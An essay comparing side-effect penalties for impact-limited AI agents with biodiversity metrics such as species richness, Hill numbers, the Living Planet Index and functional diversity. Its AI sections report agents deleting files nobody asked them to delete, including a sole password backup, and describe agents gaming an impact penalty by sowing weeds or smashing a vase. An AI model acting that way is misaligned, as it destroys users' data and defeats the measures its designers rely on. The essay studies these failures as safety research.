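# Measuring loss in conservation biology and specifying what an AI must preserve

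## What an impact-limited agent has to be told

An impact-limited agent is an AI system that is penalised for changing the world more than its task requires, or barred from doing so. The idea appeals to safety researchers because it seems to avoid the much harder job of writing down everything people value. A system that does its work and leaves the rest alone should do little harm, even if nobody has explained to it what harm is. But every action changes something, so somebody still has to decide which changes count as losses and how large each loss is.

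Conservation biologists have argued over that decision for decades. They disagree about whether to protect the number of species in a place, the roles those species play or the benefits people get from them. They also disagree about which state of a landscape to compare the present one with, and about what to do when a habitat survives only because someone keeps cutting, burning or grazing it. Each dispute has a counterpart in the design of an impact-limited agent. Few published works compare the two fields, so most of the parallels drawn here are inference. Findings and arguments from published works appear with their sources.

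### Vases and omelettes

A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. The standard example in AI is a robot that has to carry a box across a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) pointed out that the robot will probably knock the vase over if its designer rewards it only for moving the box.

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, contrasts breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette, and defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent could have avoided while still meeting its objective. A robot can walk around a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect. Permanence alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because both changes are permanent.

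*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write and run code, applies much the same test. Among other conditions, it counts an outcome as unintended only if a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without causing it. If a user wants temporary files deleted and the agent also deletes unrelated files from the same folder, the extra deletions are an avoidable side effect, like the broken vase.

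Current agents sometimes take actions that nobody asked for. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four agent products to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were trash, two belonged to a project, and the fifth was an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the backup. *SNARE* (2026) reports 10,000 runs across 20 pairings of agent and model, in which about one harmless request in five led to an unauthorised action. Its scenarios were designed to draw out this behaviour, so one in five is not a rate for everyday use. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called smolagents running GPT-5. It deleted files without being asked in 24% of file-management tasks and in none of the code-writing tasks.

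### Why designers want more than a list

Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase would not prevent other kinds of damage. Amodei and colleagues point out that it might also short out a socket or gouge a wall, and that no designer will think of everything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, likewise describes explicit lists of constraints as labour-intensive and brittle. The list also has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine a designer who tells a powerful AI not to kill anyone, then has to add that it must not imprison anyone, then that it must not make people less happy or less free, and so on.

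There are also positive reasons to want one general penalty. Side effects are similar across jobs, as Amodei and colleagues observe. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that works for one might work for the other. People have also arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to hurt than to help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task, which a designer can anticipate fairly well, and a part about everything else, which a designer mostly can't. It describes a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the second part.

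Listing what an agent may touch does work. Qu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a paragraph stating the agent's permissions, and the agent Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and 0% with it. They suspect that the paragraph lets an agent match text instead of working out the limits for itself. Someone also has to write a new paragraph for each job, and users rarely do. For hazards that designers already know about, *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific actions that a machine can check, such as running a destructive command. That seems sensible, but it doesn't cover damage that nobody thought to list, which was the original concern.

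### The penalty and its three settings

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general penalty in a form that covers most proposals. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, and the rest is the impact penalty, which the designer subtracts in proportion to the change the agent has caused. The designer must choose three things.

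The baseline is the state of the world against which the designer measures change, and it determines which changes the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the world as the agent found it, the agent is penalized for every change since then, including changes other people caused. Using the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing limits the penalty to the difference the agent made.

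The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. It determines what counts as a loss and how large each loss is relative to others.

The scale, β, is the penalty for one unit of deviation. In an invented example, breaking a vase and breaking an egg each give d = 1. The robot gets 1 extra point for taking a shortcut through the vase and 50 for making an omelette. If β is 10, the shortcut brings a net loss of 9 points and the omelette a net gain of 40, so the robot walks round the vase and breaks the egg. If β is 0.5, it breaks the vase too, and if β is 100, it doesn't make the omelette. Any value between 1 and 50 gives the right behaviour.

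Now suppose the delivery is urgent and the shortcut earns 60 points. No value of β will save the vase and still allow the omelette. Krakovna defines a side effect as damage the task does not need, whereas the formula makes the agent avoid damage whose penalty outweighs the reward gained by causing it. These are usually the same, but the agent will still cause avoidable damage when the reward is large enough. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose earlier version of the formula has the same structure, guard against part of this by capping the task reward but not the penalty, so that no reward can outweigh an enormous impact.

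Finding a good β is also hard in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 in small grid worlds. For each penalty, they kept the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer outside the laboratory has no such measure, and one who had it could reward the agent for it directly. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. *RLVP* describes how an agent can learn to do nothing during training. When the penalty is the only signal it learns from, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop acting.

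Still, β only sets the size of the penalty, so adjusting it doesn't help if d measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will prefer a reaction that gives off a little poison to one that gives off a lot of oxygen. A β high enough to prevent this would also shut down the plant. Measured impact can also depend on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may register as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat a more extreme case, in which an AI works out that its actions have moved the Earth very slightly, enough to shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If d counts displaced mass, killing everyone alive is negligible by comparison. They conclude that a meaningful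 definition of impact depends on which changes people care about.

The best-known deviation measures try to work with less information than that. Relative reachability averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a chosen set of other goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines elements of both in a measure of how many goals humans can attain.

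### The same choice in conservation

A conservation agency also has to choose its own d, and three candidates are common. Species richness is the number of species in an area. Functional diversity is the range of traits or ecological roles among the species present. An ecosystem service is a benefit people receive from an ecosystem, such as crop pollination.

*Effects of Climate and Land Use on Different Facets of Mammal Diversity* observes that biologists have sometimes used richness as a proxy for the other facets of diversity, though fewer now think it can serve as one. International policy doesn't settle what an agency should protect, either. The Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the main global agreement on biodiversity, stresses ecosystem functions and services alongside biodiversity itself, according to *Systematic conservation planning for nature recovery*. An agency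 with limited land and money therefore has to decide how much of each to protect.

The choice of measure affects which places get protected. Spain plans to add about 65,000 megawatts of solar power between 2020 and 2030, much of it on the flat, open farmland where steppe birds nest. Medrano‐Vizcaíno, Mougeot and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the exposure of taxonomic, functional, and phylogenetic diversity of steppe birds*, divided the country into ten-kilometre squares and scored each for species richness, functional diversity and phylogenetic diversity, which is the amount of evolutionary history its species represent. They then looked for the 30% of squares most worth protecting. The most balanced plan they found gave all three measures equal weight, but it captured only 68.5% of the top squares for richness, 75.5% for functional diversity and 59.7% for phylogenetic diversity. Some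 of the disagreement between the measures comes from the method, because the researchers deliberately removed the effect of species numbers from the functional and phylogenetic scores.

Other regions show more agreement. *Multi-Objective Spatial Prioritisation for Protected-Area Network Expansion in Xinjiang, China* compares plans for biodiversity, for links between habitats and for ecosystem services, each with a 30% target. About two-thirds of the land was common to all three. The study attributes this mainly to cost, since all three plans favoured the same cheap, thinly populated land in the south.

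In *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons*, Bhalla and Loring (2026) argue that no single indicator captures biodiversity and that nobody can assign biological value without making a value judgement. Naiff and Goel make a very similar argument about impact, though researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work.

### A pipe through a meadow

The rest of the comparison uses one invented example. A robot must lay a pipe through a meadow by one of four routes, all equally short, cheap and reliable. Eight species live there, in four roles. Three are grasses. One is a clover that fixes nitrogen, meaning it turns nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Two are pollinators: a bumblebee that pollinates a nearby crop and a hoverfly that does not. The last two are other wildflowers, a common daisy and an orchid that grows nowhere else on Earth.

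| Route | What it destroys | Species left (of 8) | Roles left (of 4) | Crop pollination | Species lost worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | two grasses | 6 (worst) | 4 | continues | 0 |
| South | the clover | 7 | 3 (worst) | continues | 0 |
| East | the bumblebee | 7 | 4 | stops (worst) | 0 |
| West | the orchid | 7 | 4 | continues | 1 (worst) |

North is the worst route by richness, South by roles, East by services and West by global extinction. Each measure also scores the other three routes equally. A robot whose d counts lost roles therefore has no reason to avoid West, even though that route would wipe out the orchid.

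Adjusting β doesn't help here, because the four routes earn the same task reward. At any positive β, the robot takes a route with the lowest d, so its choice depends entirely on the deviation measure. Adding the measures together doesn't help either. If each species lost from the meadow, each role lost, each service lost and each global extinction counts as one point, every route scores two. The tie is an accident of the example, but breaking it requires deciding that an orchid is worth more or less than a crop's pollinator.

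A farmer mows the meadow each autumn, and if everyone leaves it alone it turns to scrub. "Doing nothing" and "keeping the meadow as it is" are therefore different baselines.

In a real meadow, bumblebees visit clover as well as crops, so East might eventually cause the meadow to lose its clover too. The example keeps the losses separate to make it easy to see what each measure misses.

A larger worry about the comparison is that an AI agent searches for ways to score well and can find flaws in the measure, whereas grasses do not rearrange themselves to exploit an agency's poor choice of measure. A robot penalised for lost species could flatten two grasses, then bring the species count back to eight by scattering the seeds of two common weeds. Amodei and colleagues give a stranger case, in which an agent penalised for having influence smashes a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

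*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tests AI agents in something like an ecology, a board where dots of "life" spread and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. The board can show whether an agent disturbs living patterns. It has no crop to pollinate and no orchid, so it offers little help in deciding which disturbances matter most. Evidence from ecology is more useful for that, because ecologists have spent years finding out which losses each measure misses. That evidence is a weaker guide to how well a measure will work once an AI agent optimises against it, although developers and landowners also have reasons to game an agency's numbers.

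## Counting species and counting individuals

A designer who wants the pipe-laying robot to spare the meadow could penalise it for each species it removes. Ecologists call the number of species in a place its species richness, and they rely on this count more than on any other measure. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 194 articles that pooled evidence on how biodiversity responds to environmental change. Of the 237 comparisons in those articles, 80% used species richness and 18% used it alone. Policymakers use the term too. Fletcher and colleagues searched a database of policy documents and found it in 19,174 published between 1985 and 2023.

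Species richness is appealing because surveyors can collect the data with fairly simple methods and a minister can understand the result without training. A fall in richness also seems to mean simply that a species that used to live here no longer does. But Fletcher and colleagues think richness is the wrong measure for most conservation purposes, and several of their reasons would also apply to a robot.

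### Common species and rare ones

Richness gives a species with one individual the same weight as a species with a million. The Hill numbers, a family of diversity measures, let an ecologist change that weighting:

D = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_i is the share of all individuals that belong to species i, and the ecologist chooses q. When q is 0, every species present adds 1 to the sum, so D is the species richness. Larger values of q give common species more influence. At q = 2, D is 1 divided by the chance that two random draws from the community give the same species. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit as q approaches 1.

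Suppose two communities have four species each. In the first, each species has 25% of the individuals, and D is 4 whatever the value of q. In the second, one species has 97% of the individuals and the other three have 1% each. D is still 4 at q = 0, but it is about 1.18 at q = 1 and 1.06 at q = 2. A visitor to the second community would see almost only the dominant species, and D reflects this at the higher values of q.

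If an agent destroys the three rare species, D falls from 4 to 1 at q = 0, a loss of 75%, but only from 1.06 to 1 at q = 2, a loss of about 6%. If a designer built an impact penalty from a Hill number, the choice of q would therefore set how heavily the agent is penalized for destroying rare things. The mathematics doesn't determine which value to use.

The Hill numbers also depend only on each species' share of the total. If the robot killed 90% of the individuals of each species in the meadow, D would stay the same at every value of q.

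### What richness leaves out

Surveyors rarely find every species in a place. The more individuals they examine, the more species they find, so a longer survey can make the same meadow look richer in species. Statisticians can correct for this, but as Fletcher and colleagues explain, the best models estimate rare species partly from the behaviour of common ones, and rare species often behave differently. Specialists therefore often advise leaving rare species out when assessing a conservation project, even though the project may be meant to protect them. The size and position of the plots also affect the count. A plot beside a different habitat may pick up animals that live in and depend on that habitat instead.

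An agent in a simulation may have a complete record of its world, in which case sampling errors would not affect it, but a robot in a real meadow would be subject to the same errors as the surveyors.

Better data would not solve the other problems. Richness stays the same if four species vanish and four others arrive. It also does not reflect how well each species is doing, since one stray animal adds as much to the count as a large breeding population. Fletcher and colleagues mention wildlife-friendly farmland in Costa Rica where richness can be high, although many species are less likely to breed there than in protected areas nearby.

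Richness rises when a single individual of a new species arrives, but it falls only when the last individual of a species is gone. A place can therefore lose most of its animals over many years while its richness holds steady or even rises.

One weed seedling can therefore cancel the loss of an entire species, and the robot that flattened two grasses and scattered the seeds of two weeds exploited this. A designer could close the loophole by comparing lists of species instead of totals. The Jaccard index does this by dividing the number of species that two lists share by the number that appear on either. After the robot flattens two of the eight species, the index is 6/8, or 0.75. If it then sows two weeds, richness returns to eight but the index drops to 6/10, so a penalty based on the index would increase. But that penalty would also apply if the robot introduced a harmless plant, and it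 would still treat the orchid and the daisy alike.

These gaps can change which policy looks best. In southwestern Ghana, low-yield farming looks better if we count only the bird species on farmland, because their number falls steeply as crop yields rise. But low-yield farming needs more land to grow the same amount of food. Fletcher and colleagues report estimates of how each bird species would fare if the region kept its food production at the 2007 level. With low-yield farming alone, almost half the species would have at most half the population they would have without farming. With high-yield farming and the spared land left as forest, no species would fall that far. Most of the region's endemic and threatened birds do better when farming takes up less land.

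### An abandoned farm in England

The clearest case in the paper is a farm in northeast England that its managers left to turn back into woodland. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird surveys that Broughton and others had published in 2022. During those years the fields became shrubland. Woodland birds increased in both species and individuals, as the managers had intended, but the total number of species fell because farmland birds disappeared.

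Other measures gave different results for the same birds. The Hill number at q = 1 fell, as did an estimate of richness that allows for species the surveyors missed. The Hill number at q = 2 rose slightly, because it gives more weight to common species.

Fletcher and colleagues conclude that total richness is a misleading measure of whether the project met its goal. They are right given that goal, but the fall in richness would have been a useful warning to someone who wanted to keep the farmland birds. Counting only woodland birds solves the problem because the managers had already said which birds they wanted. Designers of impact-limited agents hope to avoid having to specify what they want in this way.

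### Whether local places are losing species

Few ecologists doubt that people have sped up extinction worldwide. The *Living Planet Report 2026*, from the conservation organisation WWF, puts the current rate at at least 100 times the rate before humans. Ecologists disagree about whether a typical patch of land or sea is also losing species.

In 2013 Vellend and colleagues pooled studies of plants from around the world and found no net change in local species richness, as Fletcher and colleagues recount. Dornelas and colleagues (2014) ran a broader test in *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss*, using 100 sets of repeated surveys that covered 35,613 species of mammals, birds, fish, invertebrates and plants. They predicted that most sets would show a decline, but richness rose in 59 and fell in 41. The trend was very close to zero in 65 of the sets and also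 overall.

The species present changed far more than the number of species. In 79 of the 100 sets, the Jaccard index between each survey and the first one fell over time. The average fall was 0.01 a year, which Dornelas and colleagues describe as a change in about 10% of the species per decade. Their simulations of communities in which species came and went at random produced far less change.

Gonzalez and colleagues published a critique of the no-net-loss papers in 2016, and Cardinale and colleagues returned to the subject in 2018. In *The global human impact on biodiversity* (2025), Keck, Peller and colleagues objected that repeated surveys generally lack a comparison site free of human pressure. Such surveys may also cover too few sites or measure them inaccurately, and interpreting them requires a sound estimate of how much change to expect by chance. Dornelas and colleagues themselves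 note that most of their data come from the past 40 years, so the records may begin after much of the damage was done.

Keck and colleagues instead collected published studies that compared sites under a particular pressure, such as pollution or a change in land use, with reference sites. Across 1,139 comparisons of local richness from 727 publications, the affected sites had about 17% fewer species on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 25%. *A meta-analysis of declines in local species richness from human disturbances* (Murphy and Romanuk, 2013) had earlier compared disturbed and undisturbed habitats and found a similar loss, 18.3%.

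This design has its own weakness: more than 95% of the studies that Keck and colleagues used had no measurements from before the damage, so the comparison depends on the two groups of sites having been alike to begin with. The design estimates what a pressure does to the places it affects, whereas repeated surveys estimate what has happened to the places that people monitor, including any that are recovering or gaining species. The two results could therefore both be true. For example, if one site in five loses 17% of its species and the other four each gain 4%, the average across all five barely changes.

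Designers of impact-limited agents face a similar choice of baseline. They can use the world as the agent found it, which is like comparing a site with its own past. Or they can try to estimate what the world would have been like without the intervention, which is like comparing the site with an unaffected one.

In *Habitat-specific trends in taxonomic, functional, and phylogenetic diversity in European plant communities*, Kambach, Jandt and colleagues (2026) analysed the newest large set of repeated surveys, 57,390 series from European vegetation plots. Species numbers rose by an average of 0.2% a year, which would add one species every 25 years to a plot with 20. Non-native plants increased, as did generalists, which can live in many habitats. Habitat specialists showed no significant trend. The study covers only plants on one continent, and more than half of the series consist of only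 two surveys. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in local plant species numbers in Europe.

The direction of some trends depends on whether changes are measured as percentages or as numbers of species. Kambach and colleagues found an increase in threatened species per plot when they averaged percentage changes, but a decrease when they averaged changes in the number itself. For example, if one plot goes from 1 threatened species to 2, a gain of 100%, and another goes from 10 to 8, a loss of 20%, the average percentage change is a gain of 40%, even though the sum of their counts falls from 11 to 10.

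### Local richness, turnover and extinction

Local richness is the number of species in one place, turnover is the replacement of some species there by others, and global extinction is the loss of a species everywhere. Local richness can rise while species go extinct. Imagine ten meadows that share seven common species, each with one orchid species that grows nowhere else. Over a century, every meadow loses its orchid and gains the same two introduced weeds. Richness rises from eight to nine in each meadow, but the total across all ten falls from 17 species to nine, and ten orchid species are extinct.

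Dornelas and colleagues suggest a version of this as one explanation for their results. Trade and transport carry species to new places, where they replace residents, so local richness can stay level or even rise while the world loses species. They stress that local richness can hold steady even during a mass extinction. The new species may also function differently in the ecosystem. When seaweed takes over a damaged coral reef, for instance, the new community may not support the same fisheries or protect the coast as well.

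Introduced species can also lower the count. At the sites Murphy and Romanuk compared, invasions were associated with a 23.7% loss of species, one of the largest effects of any pressure they examined. Non-native plants can therefore add to richness across thousands of ordinary plots while particular invaders sharply reduce it where they take over. An agency that left introduced species out of the count would have to explain why a plant's origin matters more than its presence.

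In the orchid example, the ten meadows also become more alike, a change ecologists call biotic homogenisation. This has happened in some places, including grasslands in the Seewinkel region of Austria, where *Local-scale increase masks landscape-scale loss of species richness in managed Pannonian grasslands* (2025) reports that the average number of species per plot rose from 18.3 in 2013 to 21 in 2024. The number recorded across the whole region did not change, but the overlap between plots rose from 21% of species to 29% as common species spread and scarcer ones retreated.

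Homogenisation is not a general rule, though. *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization* (2024) finds that communities have grown apart about as often as they have grown alike. Keck and colleagues found no overall homogenisation either. Human pressures tended to make communities more alike over large areas and less alike over small ones. Both teams studying richness found that species composition has changed substantially, and Keck and colleagues found a clear shift under all five pressures they examined. An agent penalised only for a fall in local richness could change species composition, the change that both kinds of study detect most clearly, and incur little or no penalty.

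### The Living Planet Index

Species richness falls only when the last individual of a species has gone, so Fletcher and colleagues recommend recording how many individuals of each species there are. The best-known measure of this kind is the Living Planet Index, which WWF publishes every two years and the Zoological Society of London manages. It tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. In the 2026 edition, WWF reports an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

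The 73% figure is an average of the changes in 35,803 monitored populations, as Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. Exactly half of those populations were declining, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. The figure does not mean that 73% of wild animals have died or that 73% of species are in decline.

The index can fall this far while so many populations are growing partly because it uses a geometric mean. For each population, analysts divide each year's number by the previous year's. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios (the nth root of the product of n ratios) in stages, from populations to species and then to larger groups and regions. They multiply the previous year's index by the result to get the new index.

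If ten species each have one population of 100 individuals, and one population falls to 1 while the others do not change, species richness is still ten. The total number of individuals drops from 1,000 to 901, a fall of 9.9%. The geometric mean of the ten ratios of final to initial population size is the tenth root of 0.01, or about 0.63, a fall of 37%.

The choice of average matters even more if an agent acts on it. Suppose that to finish its task, an agent must either cause that collapse or reduce all ten populations to 80.

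| Damage | Species left | Fall in total individuals | Fall in geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population falls from 100 to 1 | 10 | 9.9% | 37% |
| All ten fall from 100 to 80 | 10 | 20% | 20% |

If the designer penalises the fall in total individuals, the agent nearly wipes out one population, whereas if the penalty is on the fall in the geometric mean, it thins all ten. A penalty on lost species gives it no reason to prefer either. If the ten populations are the last of their species, thinning them all is probably better. If they are ten interchangeable herds of sheep, the farmer might prefer to lose most of one herd. Any designer who combines many effects into one number faces this choice, including one who counts the states an agent can still reach.

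The index's managers value the geometric mean for its sensitivity, because populations shrink before species disappear and an early signal gives people time to act (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025, *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*). Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, criticise other parts of the calculation but defend this one. They argue that populations grow and shrink by multiplication, so a doubling in one should cancel a halving in another. It does with a geometric mean, whereas a simple total would show a 25% gain if two populations of 100 became 200 and 50.

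### How firm the number is

That sensitivity also lets a few populations dominate the result. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, recalculated the index with an earlier set of 14,700 populations, which showed an average decline of more than 50%. When they removed the 354 populations (2.4%) with the steepest declines, the index showed a slight increase. Removing the fastest-growing 2.4% instead deepened the decline to 71%.

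Removing the worst cases from an average always improves it, and a genuine population crash is still a loss, but the result matters because so few cases produced the global figure. Leung and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from ordinary ones. About 1% of populations belonged to clusters of extreme decline and 0.4% to clusters of extreme growth. The remaining 98.6% showed no average global trend, although some groups, including freshwater mammals and birds in the Indo-Pacific, were clearly declining.

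Most of the extreme trends came from populations with few records. Some of these populations may have been animals only passing through the survey area. Others may have really collapsed, either in poorly monitored regions or where researchers stopped counting once the animals had almost gone. Leung and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, so their result does not justify discarding the extreme cases.

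Toszogyova and colleagues looked for errors in the calculation itself. The index multiplies each year's change by all the earlier changes, so a sharp fall in the 1970s lowers every later value, and the records from those years are sparse. For 1974 to 1977, a single population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians of the Palearctic, the region that includes Europe and northern Asia. The region's land index ended 17% below its 1970 level with that population's four records included, and 72% above it without them. The index's managers have since removed the population from the global index, but other groups still depend on one population in some years.

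Zeros cause a different problem, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero. One local extinction would therefore reduce the whole index to zero. To avoid this, when a population's record contains a zero, the analysts add 1% of the population's average size to every value in the record. In the ten-species example, a population that fell from 100 to 0 would enter the calculation as a fall from 101 to 1, and the geometric mean would drop by 37%. If the analysts added 0.1% instead, which would be just as arbitrary, the same decline in animals would lower the mean by 50%.

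More records end at zero than begin at zero, perhaps because few researchers start monitoring a species where it is absent. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the global decline shrank from about 67% to 48%. But some of those zeros are real extinctions, the most serious losses in the data. The paper proposes analysing extinction and colonisation separately instead of including them in an average of growth rates. That seems right, and it would also suit an impact penalty, since some designers may want total destruction to be penalised more heavily than any large reduction.

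Weighting matters as much as the handling of zeros. Scientists have monitored Europe and North America far more closely than the tropics, where many more species live. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, weighted each region and group in proportion to its number of species. This raised the average decline for 1970 to 2012 from 20% to 58%, using the same data. The weights correct the imbalance in monitoring, but they also give great influence to the few tropical records.

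McRae and colleagues accept many of these criticisms, including the index's sensitivity to extreme trends and zeros, and call uneven data its main limitation. They also cite an analysis that accounted for the clustering of trends in space, in time and among related species. It found too much uncertainty to detect any significant trend in the Living Planet data or in nine other collections.

None of this shows that wildlife is doing well, and Toszogyova and colleagues warn against reading their results that way. Many habitats became farms or towns before anyone surveyed them, so their losses never entered the database. Researchers also often work in protected areas, where populations may be more stable. On the other hand, some choose species because they are in trouble, which can make the overall decline look worse. The safest reading of the 73% is that some monitored populations have fallen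 very steeply, but the figure is a poor guide to what has happened to a typical one.

Comparing editions of the index also requires care. The index reported an average decline of 69% in 2022 and 73% in both 2024 and 2026. Ritchie points out that the change came almost entirely from new data and new rules, which revised the values all the way back to 1970. For example, the 2022 edition included non-native species, and later editions do not.

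An average like this would also be too coarse for a robot in one meadow. Hébert, Jousse and colleagues, in *Biodiversity indicators miss local and short-term change*, asked 78 scientists and practitioners at a 2023 workshop where six common indicators would be useful, assuming perfect data. The participants judged none of the six suitable for tracking trends in a single park or municipality, and had little confidence in the set over periods shorter than six years. At national scale, a few extreme populations could also hide a general improvement or create the appearance of one, according to *Global monitoring for biodiversity* (2024). An agent that must predict the effect of its next action needs a measure that responds almost immediately to changes within one site.

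### What is missing from any count

Unlike richness, a count of the individuals in each species shows a decline before the last animal dies, and it shows which species is declining. But it still includes only what surveyors find. *Global impoverishment of natural vegetation revealed by dark diversity* examines the species that could live at a site but don't. Natural vegetation was poorer where there was more human activity in the surrounding region, but this showed up only when the researchers measured the share of the region's suitable species that were present at each site. Two meadows with 20 plant species each have the same richness, but if one has suitable conditions for 25 of the region's species and the other for 80, the second is missing far more.

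A count also gives no reason to treat one species differently from another. Halving the clover would lower the geometric mean as much as halving the daisies, although the clover is the meadow's only nitrogen fixer. The designer could give the clover a larger weight, but would have to learn about its role from another source.

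## Functional diversity: protecting roles instead of names

A designer who wants an agent to treat clover and daisies differently has to know what each does. Ecologists describe this through functional traits, the characteristics that influence how an organism responds to its surroundings or affects them. Díaz and Cabido's examples in *Vive la différence* (2001) include leaf size, canopy height and the ability to fix nitrogen.

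Species with similar traits form a functional group. Grassland studies often sort plants into grasses, legumes (the family of clover and beans) and other herbs. Functional diversity depends on how many groups there are and which ones they are.

Species richness is an unreliable guide to functional diversity. Species tend to cluster in a few functional groups, and Díaz and Cabido point out that damage usually falls on some groups more than others. If the meadow loses all three of its grasses, it loses a role. If it loses one grass, one pollinator and one wildflower, it has lost just as many species but still has all four roles.

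The designer has to choose how to group species into roles, though. Díaz and Cabido call these groups arbitrary divisions of a fairly continuous range of traits, and say that the right division depends on the question. The meadow's bumblebee and hoverfly are both pollinators, so losing the bumblebee leaves all four roles filled. If the designer separates pollinators that visit the crop from those that don't, the same loss removes a role. If the designer keeps splitting roles until each contains one species, counting roles is the same as counting species.

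### Measuring differences without drawing groups

A continuous measure avoids the need for groups. Lepš, de Bello and colleagues (2006), in *Quantifying and interpreting functional diversity of natural communities*, favour one called Rao's Q:

Q = Σ d_ij p_i p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of species i and species j in the community, and d_ij is the difference between their traits, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The sum covers every ordered pair, so it counts each pair of species twice. Q is the average difference between two individuals picked at random. If every species differs completely from every other, Q is the chance that the two individuals belong to different species, which is 1 minus the reciprocal of the Hill number at q = 2.

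Suppose a deep-rooted grass, a shallow-rooted grass and a shallow-rooted clover each cover a third of a meadow. If nitrogen fixing is the only trait considered, the two grasses are identical and each differs completely from the clover. Four of the nine ordered pairs combine the clover with a grass, so Q is 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.44. The table shows what happens when one plant disappears and the other two share the space equally. The last column averages the two traits.

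| Plant lost | Q, nitrogen fixing | Q, rooting depth | Q, both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| clover | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| deep-rooted grass | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| shallow-rooted grass | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The worst loss is the clover if the designer chooses nitrogen fixing and the deep-rooted grass if the designer chooses rooting depth. The two losses tie if the designer uses both traits. Losing the shallow-rooted grass raises Q in every column, because the two remaining plants differ more from each other than the original three did on average. An agent penalised for lowering Q would therefore have no reason to spare that grass, and would have a reason to destroy it if the designer also rewarded increases.

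In real communities, measured diversity also depends on which traits are chosen. Lepš and colleagues contrast a mature forest, where plants vary greatly in height but hardly any keep a lasting store of seeds in the soil, with a pasture, where heights are similar and seed stores vary more. Measured by height, the forest is more diverse. But variety in seed stores probably matters more to how well a community recovers after something destroys the plants above ground.

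An ecologist who uses many traits still has to choose which ones to include. If the traits have equal weight, Q is the average of its values for each trait alone, so adding an irrelevant trait reduces the weight of the relevant ones. Using both the volume and the mass of seeds counts seed size twice. Lepš and colleagues warn against including a trait just because the data are available, and advise choosing traits in advance for their relevance to the process of interest. A designer who requires an agent to preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals has a similar problem in choosing those goals.

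Even the shares p_i depend on whether ecologists calculate them from the weight of each species or from how often it turns up at sampling points. Lepš and colleagues tried both methods on 15 plots of French alpine grassland, using a related index. The two methods' results did not correlate for flowering height or for the dry matter in leaves.

### What the grassland experiments found

The case for protecting roles depends on whether roles predict ecosystem processes better than the number of species does. Tilman, Knops and colleagues (1997), in *The influence of functional diversity and composition on ecosystem processes*, tested this in a Minnesota field they had burned, stripped of its top layer of soil and ploughed. They laid out 289 plots, each 13 metres square, with up to 32 species from up to five functional groups: cool-season grasses, warm-season grasses, legumes, other herbs and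 woody plants. Fourteen plots had eight species from a single group and eleven had eight species spread across all five, which helped separate the effect of groups from that of species numbers.

The researchers then clipped, dried and weighed strips of the vegetation to estimate productivity. They also measured the nitrogen in the plants and soil and the light that reached the ground. On its own, the number of species accounted for about 4% of the variation in productivity, and the number of groups for about 9%. For light, the figures were about 6% and 12%. When the team also considered which groups were present, the identity and number of groups were the main factors behind productivity, light and plant nitrogen.

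Díaz and Cabido gathered similar results from over 20 studies. In the results they list, the identity of the groups had a detectable effect on more than four-fifths of the processes tested. The number of species and the number of groups each had a positive effect on a little over a third. The comparison favours identity, because they included both positive and negative effects of identity but only positive effects of the two counts. Still, it suggests that a penalty based on the number of roles lost might reflect damage little better than one based on the number of species lost, and that the designer would need to know which role had gone.

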